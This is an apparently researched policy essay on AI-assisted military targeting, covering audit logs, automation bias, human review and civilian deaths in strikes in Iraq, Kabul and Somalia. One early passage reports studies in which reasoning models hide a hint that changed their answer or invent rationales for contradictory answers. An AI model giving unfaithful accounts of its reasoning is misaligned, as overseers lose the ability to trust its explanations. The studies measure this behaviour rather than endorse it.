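An obvious remedy for complexity is to have the system show the basis for its recommendations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps when a model relies on irrelevant cues. In the experiment, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when some of them saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Others also saw a picture highlighting the irrelevant parts of the X-ray that the model had used, and their accuracy fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance, so the explanation gave little or no protection.

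Written explanations can make people more likely to accept a model's mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people factual questions with a language model's answers, some of which were wrong, and varied whether the answers came with explanations and whether they listed sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

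These studies used ordinary questions and medical cases, so their numbers may not apply to trained targeting staff. The result about sources still makes sense, because a source gives the reader something new to check that a plausible paragraph does not.

A model's explanation also may not give the real reasons for its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

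Rates were much lower in another test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be making up at least one of them. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 0.04%.

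The two tests measure different things, because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, while the paired questions contain no hint. Neither test shows how often current models in a targeting system would give false reasons. An army could run a similar test by removing one piece of evidence from a target's file, then checking whether the ranking changes and whether the model's original reasons mentioned that evidence. It would need the original file and model version to repeat the test after a mistaken strike.

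### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. In al-Qaim, near Iraq's border with Syria, a 20-year-old construction student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi heard the noise and went outside. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), an American missile hit the car he was standing next to and killed him. His brother said it took the family two days to gather his remains.

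That month, Moore told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets of these strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. The family says it received no compensation, and the letter did not explain what had happened.

Two years after the strike, reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths in war, reports the answers in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A spokesperson first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

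The statements could both be true, although Airwars calls them apparently contradictory. If nobody recorded the use of AI, an investigator would find no indication of it even if it had been used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Records may also exist that the spokesperson's office could not see or did not look for, and outsiders cannot tell whether the records are missing or secret.

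The case does not prove that AI made a mistake. Moore said that Maven helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a human checked every step that involved AI. The software may have played no part in selecting the car. If it did mark the car, it may have done so correctly, and the failure may have been that nobody noticed a man walking up to the vehicle. Other details are also uncertain. Airwars' earlier assessment found that most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, while one listed him among a militia's dead. According to the group's archive, the military admitted that strikes that night killed two civilians but did not say whether they died in Iraq or Syria. The later investigation reports one civilian death.

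### Records that make an error traceable

A fairly short list of records could have settled the question about al-Rawi and helped to explain the Minab strike.

| Record | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| Every source, with its date and origin | An outdated entry, or several reports copied from one |
| Model version and threshold | A fault that affects other targets, or a threshold that somebody lowered |
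| The input and its score | A confident answer about an unfamiliar object |
| The screen as the reviewer saw it | A warning that never reached the reviewer |
| How long the review took | A check too short to cover the evidence |
| The reviewer's reasons for approval | An approval that only repeats the recommendation |

Much of this record-keeping could be automatic, because staff already move targets through Maven with mouse clicks and the software could save the state of the screen at each click. Review times and typed reasons would be less reliable. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a tank in a clear photograph, and a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Staff who must type a reason a hundred times a day will probably start to paste the same sentence. The logs would also be valuable to enemy spies. These problems call for protecting the logs and reading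 them sceptically, but they are weak reasons for not keeping them.

Assaad and Dorsey want developers to build in explanations and audit records from the design stage. They also point out that an approval for Maven's original use, video analysis, may not cover targeting. A useful log would therefore record what each model had been approved to do.

American rules require much less than this list. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles include traceability, but they mainly concern documented methods and data sources and do not require a log for each target. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* criticizes the principles for not explaining what should happen when traceability conflicts with speed. The 2026 defence act requires a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Such assessments could reveal a weak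 model but would not show whether it contributed to a particular strike. The status of the Biden administration's safeguards is uncertain, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that agencies had wide discretion to waive them.

In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. The first reader of a product would know from the disclosure that a model was involved, but it would help an investigator only if it stayed with the information all the way to the strike file.

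A Senate committee's proposed text for the 2027 defence bill would create a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version, also a proposal, would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, to software that helps to develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The repository would depend on somebody noticing that AI had contributed to a failure, and Central Command said it could not determine this for al-Rawi. Contracts could require suppliers to keep the necessary records, but there appears to be no public information on what Palantir's contracts require.

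Civilian law in Europe is more specific. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For face searches, the log must record when the search took place, which database the software used, the image that led to a match and who verified the result. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

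## What human reviewers catch and miss

A log can record that a person approved a recommendation, but the approval is a safeguard only if that person would have rejected a wrong one. Researchers have measured this by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Reviewers rejected most of it in some experiments and about a fifth of it in others.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 2 through, and one who catches 20% lets 8 through. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, then

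wrong approvals per recommendation = e × (1 − c)

Improving the software can reduce uncaught errors as much as improving human review. If 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 4 errors get through per 100 recommendations. Halving the software's error rate to 5% would cut that to 2, and so would raising the reviewers' catch rate to 80%.

Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. If two reviewers each catch 80% of the errors and their misses are independent, only 0.4 errors get through. A second check helps much less when both reviewers rely on the same faulty record, as at Minab. Suppose 6 of the 10 errors are visible in the image and the other 4 rest on a false record. If each reviewer catches 90% of the visible errors and none of the others, the first review leaves 4.6 errors and the second leaves about 4.1. More reviews of the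 same kind would still leave the 4 errors that rest on a false record.

An official who knew only that the first reviewer caught 54% of errors, and who assumed the two reviews were independent, would expect 2.1 errors to remain after the second. A better second reviewer might ignore the image and compare the records with public maps. If that reviewer caught 3 of the 4 false records, 1.6 errors would remain, even though the map check alone would catch just 30% of all errors.

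Agreement between a person and an AI can reinforce the person's mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample and then saw an AI recommendation. When the AI made the same mistake as a pathologist, the pathologist held to it more firmly.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a truck that the software mislabelled as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale records may have made this second kind of error. Errors of omission are harder to count because there may be no recommendation to review. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which a person rejects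 a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation without being biased. Suppose there are two possible answers, the software is right 95% of the time, an unaided reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the software is right in about 83% of cases. A reviewer who knows nothing else should therefore defer to the software every time, which results in 5 errors per 100 cases instead of 20 but catches none of the software's errors. To improve on the software, the reviewer needs to know something about when it fails, such as its poor record in snow, or to have evidence the software lacks.

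The standard military example of algorithm aversion is the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

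The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that AEGIS could not identify types of aircraft and that the Navy left that judgement to the crew. An operator picked up an identification signal that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced the contact as an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left.

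AEGIS measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and its data showed the aircraft climbing. But a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The air-defence officer passed this on to the captain without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had concluded this independently.

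The crew disregarded correct data from a machine, but the case is a weak example of algorithm aversion. The officer trusted his colleagues and did not look at the display, so he doesn't seem to have rejected its data out of distrust. The design of the ship's displays may also have contributed, since the large screens the captain used could not show altitude in real time. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the shootdown among accidents to which flaws in software development contributed.

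The head of Central Command thought the false report may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was low enough to attack the ship in any case and the captain had very little time. About seven minutes passed between first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than one minute to decide.

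### The West Point experiment

Kahn and her co-authors ran what they describe as the first experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at the US Army academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

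Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the last five, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so there was no way to be sure of the answer.

In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave a first answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. These conditions varied in whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source was described as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and whether the advice was correct. The ninth condition was a control in which participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

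| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, share of all advised rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper's text also gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, about half the 14% and 23% in its tables, and doesn't explain the difference. The separate rates it gives for AI and human advice roughly add up to the tables' totals. The smaller figures are therefore probably switches after one kind of advice divided by all advised rounds, and the larger figures are the better measure of how often people changed their minds.

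The last row is the most relevant to human review because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and the participant could have seen the right answer. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The uncertainty range for the cadets' rate is wide, however, from 4.4% to 12.1%.

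The 8% figure counts only cadets who switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. It doesn't count those whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore agreed with the AI from the start. If cadets misjudged 23% of these aircraft at first, as they did in practice, and kept those answers, about 31% of their final answers would have been wrong. They would then have caught about 69% of the AI's errors, not 92%.

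Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But the AI was presumably right in only about half of those rounds, so the cadets' figure would mean they rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figures seem to include people who already agreed with the AI and so had no answer to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching.

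The experiment has other limits. The cadets were volunteers, not serving officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They knew more about AI than the public did, but they also answered three years later, when AI tools were far more common. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' result, but accept that they cannot prove it.

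### Wrong advice in medicine and child welfare

Experienced professionals can do much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

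| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, if 10 in 100 suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers would let 8 through and very experienced readers 5 or 6. The experiment measured how people respond to what they think is AI advice, not how a particular product performs. In ordinary work, users might also lose trust in a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

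Language models can have a similar effect when doctors are free to ignore them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

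Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the loss where the advice was wrong was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice at all.

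Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

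The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves decided which sources were supportive, so the comparison does not prove that the citations changed their minds. But it complicates the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that people rely less on a language model's wrong answers when it lists sources. A source helps a reader who notices that it contradicts the answer, but it may do harm if the reader sees that it is on the right topic and takes it as confirmation. An analyst could make the same mistake with an intelligence report that mentions the right street but describes the building next door.

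Results are better in some tests of working systems, where the errors are the software's own. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings and misled pathologists into the same error in 12 of them. That rate, about one in ten wrong recommendations, is close to the cadets' and also leaves out cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake alone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in real clinics were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes and found none, but it did not test how those doctors would respond to a wrong assessment.

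The most encouraging evidence comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at an American hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when the score did not fit it. But the radiologists also had the mammogram, so access to other evidence is not enough by itself.

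### What changes the catch rate

Time and workload limit how many errors even a skilled reviewer can catch. Suppose a team receives 300 recommendations a day, of which 30 are wrong. A thorough check catches 80% of errors and a glance catches 20%, but the team has time for only 60 thorough checks. If it chooses those 60 at random and glances at the rest, it will catch about 10 of the 30 errors, a rate of 32%. Cutting the list to 60 would raise the rate to 80% without any change in staff or software.

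The effect of pressure on trust is less clear. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites research showing that automation bias increases under the stress and pressure typical of war. Yet in the pathology experiment, time pressure made AI agreement less likely to reinforce a mistake. Both could be true, since a hurried person may pay less attention to the advice as well as the evidence. Even a sceptical reviewer cannot open a second source in 20 seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. This is a concern for recommendations about whether someone belongs to an armed group, which are difficult to check.

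Reviewers also seem to do better if they form their own view before seeing the machine's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, in which both doctors and laypeople were more likely to defer to the AI if they saw its answer first. The order may matter less to overall performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

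The West Point participants always answered before they saw any advice. An analyst who looks at a Maven screen with a yellow box already on it sees the advice first, so the cadets' results may be too optimistic a guide to targeting. Hiding the box until the analyst has searched the image would prevent this, but would also lose much of the speed that armies buy the software for. A compromise would be to hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases.

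Training in AI and experience with the task appear to have different effects. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In the skin study, practising doctors resisted wrong advice better than medical students did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of training level among 20 radiology residents, though the sample was very small and the cases were written descriptions rather than images.

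By contrast, the doctors in Pakistan made many errors despite 20 hours of lessons about AI, and a little familiarity with AI may even increase reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) estimated from the original survey of about 9,000 adults that people least familiar with AI changed their answer after AI advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for those with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. No study here directly compares the two kinds of training, but an army that plans to replace experienced analysts with novices who have taken a short AI course should not expect the novices to catch as many errors.

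Telling reviewers how often a system is wrong may help them decide when to check. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI received recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, half of them with planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial cannot show which part helped, but only the traffic light was specific to each case. It would miss any error that the other models shared.

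A general assurance of quality is less useful and could do harm. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested as when it was described as still in testing. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in ordinary life. But a supplier's unsupported claim about testing could raise acceptance in the same way.

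Reviewers can also become less careful when a system really is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases, an analyst may go weeks without seeing an error and stop looking. Deployers could insert test cases with known errors into the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch. They would need to remove each test case before anyone could act on it.

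Finally, a reviewer may see that a recommendation is doubtful and still approve it because refusing takes more effort or could bring blame. In the West Point experiment, participants could change their first answer as easily as keep it. In a real headquarters, approval may take a few clicks, while a refusal may require a written reason, a senior officer's agreement or an explanation for a missed quota. The reviewer may also be blamed if the target later attacks. The child-welfare staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval to do so, so such a requirement does not always stop people. The study did not show how many more they would have overridden without it.

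The organisation creates most of the burdens that reviewers face when they refuse a recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS and concludes that doctrine, training and procedures can build automation bias into a unit's work. Kahn and colleagues add that if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is senior leaders' decision, not operator bias. To encourage honest refusals, an army could require a short written reason for approvals as well as refusals, and stop counting approvals as a measure of good work.

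## Whether AI support lowers the total number of errors

The number of mistakes a unit makes depends on how many recommendations it acts on, as well as on how many errors its reviewers catch. A unit that strikes 50 targets and gets 10% of them wrong makes 5 errors. If better software cuts its error rate to 2% but it strikes 1,000 targets, it makes 20 errors, four times as many despite the lower rate.

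A commander deciding on a single target needs the error rate, which indicates how likely that strike is to be wrong, but the total number of errors matters more to the people who live among the targets. If the number of strikes rises by a factor of k, the total falls only if the error rate drops below 1/k of its old value. With 20 times as many strikes, the rate in this example would have to drop from 10% to under 0.5%.

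Whether the software made things worse also depends on what the unit would have done without it. If the unit would have struck all 1,000 targets at the old error rate of 10%, it would have made 100 errors, so the software prevented 80. If the unit would have stopped at 50 targets, the software led to 15 extra errors and 935 extra correct strikes. Some people would accept that exchange if the extra strikes shortened the war, but nobody can determine from a count of errors whether the strikes did so.

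### Why speed tends to raise the number of cases

Suppose a targeting staff has 100 working hours a day and needs two hours to prepare a target, so it prepares 50 a day. Software then cuts the time to six minutes per target. The staff could prepare the same 50 targets in five hours and spend the other 95 checking them, which is almost two hours per target, or it could prepare 1,000 targets and do no extra checking. The same software would probably lead to very different numbers of errors in these two cases.

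Armies have strong reasons to use AI to strike more targets rather than to check each one more carefully. A force at war often has more possible targets than its staff can prepare, and some of them will move if it waits. Commanders can easily report how many targets they struck, but not how many wrongful strikes careful checking prevented. Economists call a similar pattern the rebound effect. When engines use less fuel, people drive further and lose part of the saving. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck about ten times as many targets as had been possible before Maven.

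Like targets added by lowering a threshold, the extra targets are likely to be less certain than the first ones, so an error rate measured on the first 50 may understate the rate for all 1,000.

### A trial with a fixed number of cases

The strongest evidence that AI support can improve results comes from breast screening in Sweden. The health service there decides which women to invite, so reading mammograms faster does not increase the number to be read, and a lower error rate means fewer errors.

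*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which compared two ways of reading scans from four sites. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. Under the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. Under the AI-supported procedure, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others.

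The software also marked suspicious areas, but Hernström and colleagues told the radiologists to read each scan before switching the marks on. That should have reduced automation bias, although the radiologists could see the overall risk score from the start. The software failed on 342 scans, but the researchers still counted those women in the AI group, so the results include the effect of these failures.

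*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts. The false alarms in the table are the women whom radiologists recalled for further tests, minus those who had cancer.

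| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

False alarms and interval cancers totaled 854 with AI and 858 without, so the number of errors barely changed. But with AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the share of recalls that found cancer rose from about 26% to 30%.

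The fall in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether the AI-supported procedure was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the procedure passed that test. They also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The rest is probably slow-growing cancers that women in the standard group also had but that nobody had noticed by the end of the follow-up. If so, standard reading missed more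 than the 93 cancers in the table, and AI support reduced misses by more than 11.

Some slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the patient, and treating them is also a kind of error. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, and most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on either is unknown.

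The researchers could count errors because they had evidence from outside the system. Laboratory tests on tissue showed whether a recalled woman had cancer, and a regional cancer registry helped identify cases. The control group showed what radiologists would have found without the software, and the follow-up revealed many of the cancers that both procedures had missed. An army that bombs a building has no comparable evidence unless somebody goes to the site and finds out who was inside.

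The trial tested one product with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, who knew which procedure they were using. At least one radiologist read every scan, and Gommers told The ASCO Post (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*) that the results do not support replacing radiologists. Results from Denmark were even better, though they did not come from a randomised trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

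AI support has helped less when doctors have to work out a diagnosis from a whole case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors gained almost nothing from the model even though it scored 92% on its own.

### People, AI and the two together

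That result fits a pattern across many fields. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

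The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, the combination tended to fall short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
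| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are barely better than guessing, as with the hotel reviews, overrule it at the wrong times.

These experiments date from before mid-2023, and most did not use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If individual scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

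AI agents did nearly all the work for the newer review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could be somewhat off. But the two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the general pattern more credible.

The comparison with people alone shows whether AI support reduces errors relative to earlier practice, and it favours the supporters. The comparison with AI alone gives reason for caution about human review. In the 2024 tests, analysts were more accurate than Maven, and combinations usually work best when people are more accurate than the AI. If newer models recognise objects better than analysts do, reviewers who can overrule them may introduce more errors than they remove, unless the reviewers have evidence the model lacks.

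People may make fewer errors with AI support if they get feedback on their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of 74 had told participants the right answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those studies, especially where the AI also explained its advice. No study had tested feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. But the finding is discouraging for targeting, because analysts often never learn who was in the building or vehicle they approved as a target.

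Neither review provides much evidence about the total number of errors in a war, because the experimenters usually fixed the number of cases and the reviews combine gains in accuracy with gains in speed and quality.

### What people get wrong without AI

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, drone operators and analysts followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he had loaded into the car apparently held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. An Air Force inquiry blamed poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs).

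Supporters of AI can fairly point to the Kabul strike as evidence that the human baseline is poor, but it is less clear that software would have helped. The analysts correctly saw a car, a driver and some containers, but misjudged what the driver was doing.

People also made such mistakes in a strike near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018, which killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The military had counted both as terrorists. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023), the military's review found that analysts felt pressure to strike "as quickly as possible" and disagreed about who was in the vehicle. Airwars notes that US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, denied for a year that it had killed civilians there, then admitted it.

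Maven's models had reached Somalia four months before the El Buur strike. There appears to be no public information on whether anyone used them in the strike, so it could be an error that people made with or without AI.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), comes closest to a wartime comparison. It covers the two years before and the two years after Maven's models arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

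| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a rise in the average number of deaths per strike.

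The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. The rates of 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 represent only about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, so the difference could easily be chance. A few especially deadly strikes can also change the average number of deaths. The figures still count against the claim that Maven made American strikes in Somalia much safer, because an improvement large enough to offset the extra strikes should have been visible.

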